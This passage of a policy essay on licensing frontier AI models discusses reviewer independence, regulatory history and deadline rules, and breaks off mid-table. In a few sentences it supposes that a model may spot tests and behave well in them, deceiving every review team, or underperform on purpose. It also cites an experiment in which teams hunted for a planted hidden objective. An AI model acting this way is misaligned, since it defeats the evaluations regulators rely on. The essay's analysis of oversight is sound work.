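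Landau's argument needs a correction before it can apply to licensing, because licensing can fail in two ways. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extends the theory to cover both and applies it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle. A space agency can launch when it should have waited, or wait when it could safely have launched. Adding an official who must agree to the launch makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Adding an official who can authorise the launch alone has the opposite effect. Calling an office "more reliable" therefore means little unless it is clear which error has become rarer.

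### When three reviewers behave like one

The 0.8% figure depends on mistakes being independent, an assumption engineers have learned to distrust. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance computer failed on a number too large for the software and handed control to an identical backup, which therefore failed in the same way milliseconds later. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner, the same maintenance staff serviced all three engines and left the same oil seals out of each.

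Extra reviewers reduce errors much less when their verdicts are not fully independent. Suppose that in one case in ten the evidence leads all three reviewers to the same verdict, so that together they have the error rates of a single reviewer. Three reviewers with vetoes then license 2.7% of dangerous models, more than three times the rate for independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers helps little, since even a hundred would still license 2%. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states the general rule that redundancy cannot push the failure rate below the rate of failures with a shared cause. If the reviewers always reach the same verdict, the error rates return to 20% and 10%, however many reviewers there are.

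People who review AI models can make the same errors for the same reasons. They may read the same developer's file, run the same public benchmarks, or have learned their methods at the same company. If the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, it may deceive all the teams. Sharing a superior has a similar effect, because once staff know that the director wants a licence granted by Friday, three favourable reports provide little more information than one.

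Using different people helps only partly, because teams with similar training tend to arrive at similar designs. Downer reviews experiments in which deliberately different systems were safer than identical copies, but less safe than independent ones would have been. Aircraft sometimes measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, because conditions that disrupt one instrument may not affect another. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to have one team attack the model from outside, another examine its internal workings, and a third read the training records and monitoring logs.

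Extra checks can also create new dangers. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one in ten of those failures destroys the aircraft. The risk of disaster would be about 2.8% per flight with two engines and 3.9% with four, because the extra engines increase the risk of a destructive failure by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Similarly, each additional team with access to a frontier model without its safeguards creates another opportunity for someone to steal it or for a test to go wrong. Teams should therefore work in one secure facility where possible, although they then share any weakness in its equipment.

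### When reviewers rely on each other

A reviewer who knows that two others will read the same file has less reason to review it carefully. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose their own policies or effort, and finds that several can do worse than one. In the licensing example, effort would have to fall a long way before that happened. Three reviewers with independent vetoes still stop more dangerous models than one careful reviewer who catches 80% of them, as long as each of the three catches more than about 42%. Complacency alone might not lower the catch rate that far, but it does more damage when reviewers share evidence. If each reviewer caught 50%, and shared evidence led all three to act as a single reviewer in a quarter of cases, they would license 21.9% of dangerous models, compared with 20% for the careful reviewer, and still refuse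 many safe ones.

Ting finds that duplication helps most when no agency shares the aims of the politicians who assign the work, since a second agency then limits the harm the first can do. It helps less when even one agency's aims are close to the politicians', because the others can leave the work to that agency. Duplication can also be unnecessary if the politicians can take the job away from an agency that does it badly. That threat is probably weak in AI licensing because dangerous models may be rare and their harm slow to appear, so a careless agency could keep a clean record for years.

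Scott Sagan made a related argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) about guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. More guards can mean more insiders who might help an attacker, less effort from each guard, and managers who take more risks because they feel protected. A developer might likewise cut its own testing because it expects the government to find any fault. Bunn's reply, *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that the number of guards needs careful thought but pointed out that Sagan had not shown that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same seems true of reviewers. Free-riding is more a reason to have each reviewer sign a separate verdict before seeing the others', which takes little extra effort, than a reason to have only one reviewer.

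### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Independent reviewers can still make the same mistake if the agency that employs them wants a particular answer. From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and license reactors. In 1956, its advisory committee of reactor experts warned that too little was known to be sure the proposed Fermi reactor near Detroit could operate safely at its site. The commission withheld the report from the public and granted a construction permit. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring it to publish its reports on applications. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, but nobody was injured.

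During the 1960s, more and more critics attacked the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety, siting and the environment. By 1974, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Ford signed the law splitting the old commission that October, and the NRC opened in January 1975 and took over licensing. Research and development went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the department.

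The staff who had moved to the NRC did not immediately change their habits under the new mandate. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the presidential commission under John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work.

Others think the split went too far. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, reports that many observers see the end of the old commission as a major turning point for nuclear power. American utilities did order very few reactors afterwards, but electricity demand was also growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive, so the timing is weak evidence against the split. The stronger objection is that an agency responsible only for safety gets blamed for accidents but receives no credit for useful reactors. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to update its mission to include licensing efficiently and not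 unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy. An AI licensing office could similarly be told to consider the harm from false refusals. This differs from a duty to promote the industry, because the office would gain nothing from a developer's sales.

The American centre that tests frontier models has mixed duties. When the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, its tasks included both evaluating models and guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the White House order covers, has a different conflict of interest. Its intelligence staff may want to use the same hacking abilities that its evaluators should treat as a danger. A licensing law should not leave either body to decide alone, although neither conflict shows that a test result is wrong.

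### Boeing's employees as the government's reviewers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of a new airliner itself, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf. Boeing has run a unit of such employees since 2009. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

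The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' command. Two sensors measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it repeatedly. Two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and been too little involved, to assess it independently. The House Transportation Committee's September 2020 final report blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its concealment of information and the FAA's weak oversight. It described cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts. It also cited a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents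 perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS.

A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reached a milder conclusion in January 2020. It thought the delegation system was sound and the FAA should keep it, with improvements. The two findings are compatible because delegation can work when the regulator understands a design well enough to know which parts to review itself. The FAA did not understand MCAS that well, partly because Boeing had not properly explained how powerful the software had become.

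Boeing's engineers, Boeing's delegated unit, the FAA and the authorities of other countries all approved the 737 MAX, but their approvals were far from independent because each relied heavily on the one before and much of the evidence came from Boeing. Europe's aviation regulator learned from this and reviewed the design itself before it let the aircraft fly again in January 2021.

The FAA's formal mission was not the main problem either, because Congress had removed the promotion of air travel from the agency's primary duties in 1996. But Congress kept pressing for faster certification, and a law signed less than four weeks before the first crash encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

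Congress partly reversed course in December 2020 with a law that requires the FAA to approve the people whom manufacturers choose for this work and to give them FAA advisers. Before it delegates work on critical design features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers face penalties for interfering with employees who act for the government. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made interference less likely, but that employees could still face retaliation.

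Delegation has survived these reforms. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. The FAA therefore still learns about the aircraft regularly and directly, and can compare Boeing's inspections with its own. An AI office would get the same benefits by repeating a sample of private evaluators' tests.

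### Keeping checks independent inside one office

A single office can keep most of the benefit of separate authorities if the law separates the people who test from the person who decides. At least two teams, with different methods and managers, should examine each serious danger. Each should submit a written verdict before seeing the other's. The director could set the timetable but should not be able to edit a verdict or replace a team during a review. As the earlier example showed, a third team is needed only when the first two disagree.

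The director remains a single point of failure, since someone has to combine the findings, but recording dissent limits the damage. CAIB, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, found that organisational barriers at NASA "stifled professional differences of opinion" and that an informal chain of command had developed outside the agency's rules. NRC employees can file a formal differing opinion, which a panel examines. An AI office could attach every such opinion to the licence decision, in a classified annex if necessary, and require the director to answer it. Testers who think the office is refusing a safe model should be able to dissent just as easily.

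An outside technical panel can catch errors that everyone inside the office shares. The Fermi case shows why the panel needs a right to publish its advice, and why the director should not choose its members. Repeating the whole review would slow every decision, so the panel could concentrate on disputed cases, new kinds of danger and a random sample of the rest. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to make a similar change to its reactor committee, by reducing it to its legal minimum and focusing its reviews on truly novel or noteworthy questions. Such a limit would save less time in AI, because almost every generation of models raises new questions. The office also should not decide alone what counts as new, because its staff may be overlooking what is new.

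The law should leave promotion of the AI industry to another body and protect the director from dismissal over a single decision. But the safeguards in the American cases failed mostly through pressure outside the official procedure, so the office also needs to test whether its teams are independent. It can give them models with a planted dangerous ability and count how often both teams miss it. If each team misses 20% of the planted dangers, independent teams should both miss the same one about 4% of the time. A joint rate of 12% would mean they behaved like a single reviewer in half of all cases.

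Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025, when its researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate an error rate. Fifty planted cases would produce about two joint misses at the 4% rate and six at the 12% rate, so an office would need to collect results over several years, mostly on smaller models that are cheap to alter. Planted dangers may also be easier to find than natural ones, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

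## Statutory deadlines and what happens when they expire

A legislature worried about delay can require the licensing office to decide by a fixed date, but a deadline doesn't add testers or shorten tests. Its effect depends on which days the law counts and what happens if the office hasn't decided when they run out. Two laws with the same 60-day deadline can differ completely on both points.

### Which days count

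Many review clocks start only when the authority accepts an application as complete. The FDA first takes 60 days to check an application for a new active ingredient, then aims to act on most of them within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The total wait is therefore 12 months or eight. The check is useful because reviewers can't assess a trial that is missing from the file, but it also lets an overloaded authority delay the start of the clock by finding another gap. A law can limit this delay by giving the authority a few days to list everything missing and treating the file as complete if no list arrives.

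A clock stop pauses the statutory deadline while the applicant answers questions. The European Medicines Agency has 210 days to assess a medicine, not counting these pauses, which often add months. Pausing is fair when the applicant causes the delay. But an authority could also ask an unnecessary question to gain time for other files, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the question was needed. The European agency normally sends its questions at two set points, day 120 and day 180, which gives it fewer chances to stop the clock without good reason.

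A deadline's effect also depends on who can extend it. If the authority can do so alone and without consequence, the extended period is the real deadline. Requiring the applicant's consent may be a weak check, because an applicant who expects its application to be rejected if it objects will usually agree.

### Four meanings of silence

Before 1962, a new medicine could go on sale in the United States 60 days after the company applied, unless the FDA objected. This was known as deemed approval. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. Each time she told the company that its application was incomplete, the 60 days began again. She was still doing this in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.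 A less persistent or busier reviewer might have let the deadline pass, which would have allowed the drug to go on sale. Congress then changed the law so that no new drug could be sold without the FDA's explicit approval.

Under deemed approval, an applicant gains from anything that slows the authority down, such as filing in a busy month or burying the important test among thousands of pages. The authority has a strong reason to finish on time, but also a reason to refuse, on the last day, any application it hasn't finished reviewing. If refusing is easy, deemed approval can work almost like deemed refusal.

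The rule still has sensible uses. An American company can begin testing an experimental drug in people 30 days after filing, unless the FDA puts the trial on hold. FDA staff who studied a year of commercial applications found that the agency had put about 9% of them on hold. The default does little harm here because early trials involve a small number of closely watched volunteers, and the FDA can stop a trial at any time. Neither protection applies if a developer publishes a frontier model's weights.

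Deemed refusal keeps unreviewed products off the market, but it gives the authority no reason to hurry and lets it dispose of an awkward application without explanation. Its main advantage is that the applicant can challenge a refusal in court. For this reason, France long treated two months of official silence as a refusal. In 2013 its parliament made acceptance the general rule instead, then allowed a long list of exceptions, including for public safety.

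A law can also leave the application pending after the deadline and let the applicant sue. American courts can order an agency to act when it has unreasonably delayed a decision, but they usually set a date for the agency to decide rather than deciding themselves. A lawsuit takes months, while the top model on Epoch AI's index has held its lead for a median of about seven weeks. The developer would also be suing the office that will review its next model. The right to sue is therefore most useful against very long delays.

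Many deadlines have no legal consequence, so missing one only embarrasses the authority. The FDA's targets are an example, since a drug remains unapproved if the agency is late. The agency is still under pressure to meet them, because it negotiates them with the industry in return for user fees and Congress reviews the results every five years. People have long argued about whether that pressure also makes reviewers careless.

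### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, built a mathematical model of how government agencies learn (Harvard News Office, 2008). The longer an agency studies a drug, the more it knows, but patients and companies grow impatient. A deadline makes the consequences of further delay suddenly worse on a particular day, so one would expect decisions to cluster just before it, including some on drugs the agency would have preferred to keep studying.

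Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They used data on new active ingredients approved from 1950 to 2005 to see how the timing of approvals changed after the first deadlines were introduced in 1992. The FDA did begin to approve disproportionately many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The researchers compared these drugs with those approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it was later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box", the most serious warning on an American drug label.

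According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14 of the 97 drugs approved in a two-month window close to the deadline (14%) had a severe problem, compared with 7 of the other 216 (3%).

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, most of the troubled drugs would come from that period even if deadlines did no harm. That would weaken the count of 14 out of 21 as evidence, but it does not explain why the rate was 14% in one group and 3% in the other. Throckmorton's claim also conflicts with Carpenter's data, in which only 31% of the drugs fell within the window, so the two sides must have disagreed about the dates.

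The FDA's own statistics also showed slightly more withdrawals among drugs approved close to the deadline, but the difference could have been due to chance, according to CTV News. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug chief, added that the agency never had to approve a drug it was unsure about, because it could always refuse. She was right about the rules, since a letter declining to approve an application also met the target. But the deadline pressed reviewers to decide, and it may have caused hasty refusals too, which a study of approved drugs could not detect.

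In July 2008, Carpenter admitted to errors the FDA had found in his data and published corrected figures, but he also pointed out mistakes in the FDA's own records (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). Fierce Healthcare gives both sides of the new comparison.

| Version of the data | Approved in the two months before the deadline | Approved at other times |
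|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 97 drugs, 14% with severe problems | 216 drugs, 3% |
| July 2008 | 88 drugs, 15% with severe problems | 226 drugs, 5% |

The rate near the deadline fell from more than four times the rate at other times to about three times. The corrected percentages correspond to roughly 13 troubled drugs near the deadline and 11 or 12 at other times. The finding held after the corrections that Carpenter accepted, but by a simple statistical test, moving two or three of those 13 drugs to the other group would make the difference insignificant.

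Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a richer data set and again found that decisions piled up before deadlines, and that those approvals had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also examined the FDA's outside advisory committees and suggested that a deadline may cause harm by cutting short the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers settle what to tell doctors about the risks. That would be a plausible way for the loss of a few weeks to affect safety.

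In *Time Enough for Safety*, three FDA analysts, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, also disputed the new paper. They objected that it omitted obvious confounding variables (factors that could explain both the timing and the safety problems) and that its data contained several clear errors. They reran the regressions with cleaned data and additional variables. They had an interest in defending their employer, but they also knew its records better than any outsider, and Carpenter had already had to correct one data set.

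Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who belonged to neither camp, tested the link in 2017 on 222 medicines that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. Their measure of safety problems included the FDA's public safety warnings, so it caught many more cases than Carpenter's. Medicines approved close to the deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others. But medicines reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as those with longer reviews. So a short review was not a bad sign in itself, presumably because the FDA finishes quickly when a drug is clearly good.

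The main difficulty with all these studies is that the FDA chooses when to approve a drug. It can approve an easy drug early, while a doubtful one uses up all the available time, so drugs approved just before the deadline might be more dangerous than average even if nobody rushed. Carpenter partly addressed this by comparing them with drugs approved in the months after their deadlines, which must also have been difficult cases. The Harvard News Office quotes uncorrected figures in which the drugs approved just before the deadline were two to three times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as those approved after it. The comparison is still not an experiment, because the FDA may have missed a deadline after asking for more evidence or because the company needed longer to answer, and only the first suggests that the extra time made the drug safer.

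Individual cases can't settle the matter either, and Carpenter himself said that no single case could show that two more months of review would have made a difference. The painkiller Vioxx, for example, was approved just before its deadline, and its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The first large trial to show a raised risk of heart attacks ended in March 2000, about ten months after approval, so two more months of review would probably not have revealed the risk.

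The best evidence on causation comes from internal deadlines rather than statutory ones. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021), Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li showed that drug regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major holidays. Those drugs later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. The time of year does not make a drug more dangerous, so this points more directly to haste. Another possible explanation is that officials spend December clearing difficult files they have put off all year.

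Together, the studies make it likely that a firm deadline causes some hasty approvals, although nobody has reliably measured how many. They don't show that the FDA's deadlines did more harm than good, because they count the later safety problems but not the patients who got a useful drug sooner. Psychiatric Times reports that Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued the FDA could be just as fast with less risk if Congress relied more on staffing and less on deadlines. This practical conclusion holds up fairly well despite the uncertainty about the deadlines' overall effect.

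### New chemicals before and after 2016

American chemical law is a rare case in which the default rule changed while the deadline stayed the same. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the review to 180 days. If it took no action before the review period ended, the company could generally begin production.

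This rule gave companies little reason to supply evidence, because missing data made it harder for the EPA to justify stepping in. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. By then the EPA had received notices for about 32,000 new chemicals and had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500, or 11%. Many of the rest were surely harmless, but a large share of them had not been tested to confirm this.

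Since June 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical. If it finds that the chemical is unlikely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If the EPA finds a risk or has too little information, it must restrict the chemical or call for tests. If the 90-day deadline passes without a finding, the EPA has to return the company's fee, but it must still make a finding, and the company has to wait for it.

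The new requirement also applied to notices already under review, and the number of pending cases rose above 600 before the EPA brought it down to about 300 in August 2017. But GAO reported in 2023 that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews within the 90-day limit. In May 2025 the agency said that more than 500 new chemicals were past their deadline.

The new default was not the only cause. The same law raised the standard of review and required the EPA to consider more uses and more vulnerable groups of people. GAO blamed poor workforce planning for many of the missed deadlines. The before-and-after comparison therefore shows what happens when a legislature requires a positive finding without providing enough staff to make one, but not how long the same reviews would take in a properly staffed office.

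The refund has been a weak penalty. The fee for a full notice was $16,000 under the 2018 rules and has been $37,000 since 2024, far less than the value of launching a chemical months earlier. Companies also commonly agree to suspend the clock while the EPA keeps working, because the alternative may be a restrictive order. No refund is due while the clock is stopped. If the agency paid many refunds, it would lose money it needed for reviewers.

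Pressure from a backlog can affect an agency's findings even when a missed deadline does not result in automatic approval. In 2021, EPA scientists complained that managers had pushed them to play down the hazards of new chemicals to speed up reviews. The EPA's inspector general concluded in 2024 that managers had retaliated against three scientists who had expressed differing scientific opinions. The new rule created a temptation to write favourable findings for chemicals that deemed approval would have released without any finding.

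The EPA's most recent reforms could each raise the number of reviews it completes in a month, which another deadline could not do. A rule issued in December 2024 specifies what a notice must contain, so that reviewers don't have to start again when better data arrive halfway through. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would add more than 130 scientists and other specialists to work on its chemical and pesticide backlogs.

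### Companies that restart their own clock

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American companies for risks to national security. It has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, which it can extend by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal, so the whole process takes at most 120 days.

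In practice, a review can last much longer than the statutory deadline, because companies can withdraw their notice with the committee's permission and file again. In 2023, companies filed 233 notices, withdrew 57, and filed again in 43 of those cases, or about 18% of all notices. Withdrawing is voluntary, but if a buyer refuses, the committee may advise the president to block the deal. Many deals could lawfully close without clearance, but few investors want to own a company that the government could later order them to sell. Refiling gives the committee more time to negotiate safeguards without missing a deadline.

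A restart can also serve purposes largely unrelated to the review. Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel refiled their proposed deal in September 2024, which moved the decision past the November presidential election. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered another review that spring and allowed a revised deal in June.

Courts have not always accepted such restarts. Under the Clean Water Act, a state has at most a year to decide whether a proposed dam meets its water standards, and it loses the right to decide if it doesn't act. California and Oregon agreed with the owner of dams on the Klamath River that it would withdraw and resubmit the same request every year, which it did for more than a decade. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the states had given up their right to decide. The ruling stopped a plain evasion of the deadline, but it also left the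 dams without state review, even though the people living downstream had not agreed to any of the delays.

A law on AI licensing should specify when a new filing starts a new clock. Developers often repair a model in response to test results, and the licensing office needs time to examine a substantially changed model. If a developer resubmits the same model with a new cover letter, the old clock should keep running. In both cases, the office should measure published review times from the first filing.

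### Eighteen months for a reactor

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. The order allows the clock to stop only for the applicant's failures. It also enforces the deadline by telling the NRC to cap the hourly fees it collects for a review. Once fees reach the cap, the NRC has to fund further work from elsewhere or end the review. This penalty is much more serious than the EPA's refund, since applicants and licence holders pay for most of the NRC's budget. It gives the agency a reason to be efficient, but also to stop asking questions when a case turns out harder than expected.

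The early results look good but cover very few reactors. TerraPower applied in March 2024 for permission to build a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. The NRC accepted the application that May and planned a 27-month review. Its staff finished the safety evaluation in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application. The commissioners still had to vote.

The order can't be the only reason for this. The review was already a year old when the president signed it, TerraPower had held technical talks with the NRC for years before applying, and the company needs a separate licence before it can run the plant. The order also required the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits and reorganise its staff. If reviews do become faster, the shorter deadline will be only one of several possible reasons, along with lighter requirements. The NRC had until November 2026 to write the new deadlines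 into final rules, so most of the evidence is not yet available.

### Sixty days for the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would apply deemed approval to frontier models. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules on which models are covered, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and others. Before first releasing a model, and again after substantially modifying it, the developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The agency would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

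Josh Gottheimer, the bill's main sponsor, complained in a June statement that the White House's voluntary scheme "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). His own bill would have force only when the NSA met its deadline. The NSA would have 30 days, with a single 30-day extension, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* also reports. An agency with any backlog would presumably use the extension nearly every time. The actual wait would also depend on whether the clock started when the developer filed or when the NSA had a complete file and a working copy of the model.

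Congress is unlikely to pass Gottheimer's bill soon. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A 2024 Senate bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, lapsed in the same way. Gottheimer's party, the Democrats, will control both chambers in the new Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He would still have to compete with other Democrats' plans. Lori Trahan is reworking a bill on incident reporting and audits, and Ted Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, wants the Homeland Security Department to be able to order a shutdown of the most powerful systems, according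 to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). President Trump, whose June order ruled out mandatory licensing under that scheme, might also veto a bill that required it.

The queue formula gives a rough idea of how often the NSA would run out of time. If a team could finish μ reviews a month and λ applications arrive, the share still undecided after t months is

e^(−(μ − λ)t)

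The difference μ − λ is the team's spare capacity. The table treats 30 days as one month.

| Spare capacity, reviews a month | Undecided after 30 days | Undecided after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% |
| 1 | 37% | 14% |
| 2 | 14% | 2% |

Doubling spare capacity reduces the share of applications left undecided exactly as much as doubling the deadline. Congress could pay for that capacity, which would shorten every developer's wait, or add another 60 days to the deadline, which would make some developers wait longer.

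The effect of undecided cases on safety depends on the default. Suppose, as before, that a completed review catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and that reviews of dangerous and safe models are equally likely to run out of time.

| Rule after 60 days | Spare capacity | Dangerous models released | Safe models refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | 0.5 | 49% | 6% |
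| Deemed approval | 1 | 31% | 9% |
| Deemed refusal | 0.5 | 13% | 43% |
| Deemed refusal | 1 | 17% | 22% |
| The office must still decide | either | 20% | 10% |

With the smaller spare capacity, deemed approval lets through about two and a half times as many dangerous models as a completed review would, and deemed refusal blocks more than four times as many safe ones. If the office must still decide, errors stay at the reviewers' own rates, but 37% of developers wait longer than 60 days, by an average of two months. A right to sue would change little in this example, because a court would rarely act within those two months. The figure for deemed approval may be too low, because a dangerous model is likely to take longer to review than a harmless one, as there is more to find and argue about.

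These figures assume that the office works strictly in order of arrival, even when the model at the head of the queue is already on sale. It could instead set an expired case aside until no live application was waiting. The share of applications that expired would then be

P₀ e^(−(μ − λ)t), where P₀ = 1 / (1 + λ(1 − e^(−(μ − λ)t)) / (μ − λ))

P₀ is the share of time when the team has no live application. With two applications a month and a capacity of 2.5 reviews a month, P₀ is 28%, and about 10% of applications expire instead of 37%. The gain is large because a late case no longer makes the cases behind it late. The team would still examine every model eventually.

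If models are approved automatically when a deadline expires, an office that moves expired cases to the back of the queue would examine the released models last, while people were already using them. It could reduce that danger by first checking each expired case briefly and returning the worrying ones to the front. Where a missed deadline does not bring approval, the same practice would be much harder to defend. The office could report that it had met its deadline in 90% of cases while the other developers waited until everyone else's cases were decided. A target for punctual decisions should therefore come with a limit on how long any case can remain undecided.

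An office with enough capacity for a year's applications could still miss the deadline when many arrive at once. In the earlier example of six applications filed between 16 and 24 April 2026, the last decision would have come about 64 days after filing, so under the bill that model could have gone on sale after 60 days without a decision. A developer that noticed this would have a reason to file last in a cluster.

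The default also affects whether the office gets enough staff. Drug companies accepted user fees in 1992 because they couldn't sell a medicine until the FDA had approved it, so an understaffed agency cost them money. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer facing an understaffed NSA would only have to wait 60 days, so it would have little reason to support a larger budget for reviewers. A Congress that disliked the reviews could end most of them by cutting the agency's funds, without repealing the law. If the office had to reach a decision on every model, developers would be among the first to demand more reviewers, although they might demand easier reviews too.

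A law could set a firm deadline without making approval or denial automatic when it expires. Within a few days of the deadline, a named senior official would have to sign a public statement that either allows the release and lists the unfinished tests, or extends the review to a new date and gives the reason. Officials who fear blame would probably choose the extension too often, so the law could allow only one and require the official to say which missing test result could change the decision.

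## Sorting applications by risk, conditional approval and model updates

An office that gives every model the same review spends much of its time on models that need little review. It can save that time by sorting applications into a short review and a full one, by letting a few users have a model first, and by approving routine updates in advance.

In the earlier example, the office has three teams, a full review occupies one team for 36 days, 2.25 applications arrive a month, and each waits about 98 days before its review begins. Suppose the office spends two days sorting each application and finds that seven in ten need only a six-day check. The average application then takes 17 days of a team's time, utilisation falls from 90% to about 43%, and the wait before review falls to about three days. Models that still get the full 36 days are also reviewed sooner, because they no longer wait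 behind full reviews of models that need only the short check.

The gain depends on sorting models correctly. Suppose the full review catches 80% of dangerous models, as before, and the short check catches 30%. If the office mistakenly sends one dangerous model in ten to the short check, it licenses 25% of dangerous models instead of 20%. If it missorts three in ten, it licenses 35%. The opposite mistake, giving a harmless model a full review, wastes 30 days of a team's time and delays every application behind it.

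### Which facts should decide

The computing power used in training is the easiest fact to check, because the developer knows it before the model is finished and the number is hard to dispute. But it is a better measure of what a model cost to train than of what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and a small model trained on a larger one's answers can acquire much of the larger model's skill. A low computing threshold can exempt most small models from review, but computing power alone shouldn't decide which of the others get the short review.

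Capability tests measure danger more directly, but they take days to run, and a model may underperform on purpose. They also miss dangers they weren't designed to measure. The American executive order sets its threshold with a cyber benchmark, so a model that was weak at hacking but strong in biology would fall below it. An office would need a quick test for each serious danger. Because quick tests are less accurate, it would have to set each threshold well below the level that worries it.

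The model's tools also matter. A model that can browse the internet, run code and work unattended for days can do more harm than the same model in a chat window. Models with downloadable weights should always get the full review. Testers should examine them without their safeguards, because anyone who downloads a model can remove those with a modest amount of further training.

The developer knows all these facts first, but it gains from a short review, so the office should decide which review a model gets. American device law has a sensible default for doubtful cases. A new kind of medical device with no predecessor starts in the highest risk class, and its maker can ask the FDA to move it to a lower one. The consultancy Emergo by UL counted 27 authorisations by this route in 2025. Testers on the short track need the power to move a model to the full review, and the office should give the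 full review to a random sample of short-track models so it can estimate how many it misplaced.

### Two routes for medical devices

The FDA has sorted medical devices by risk since 1976. Low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, usually need no review. Makers of moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, mostly use the 510(k) route. They must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, and often need only laboratory tests to do so. Makers of high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval (PMA), which requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually based on a clinical trial.

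*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) counts recalls up to the end of 2019 for the devices that entered the market by each route from 2008 to 2017. MedTech Dive (2026) reports the latest average review times, from an analysis by the investment bank BTIG.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
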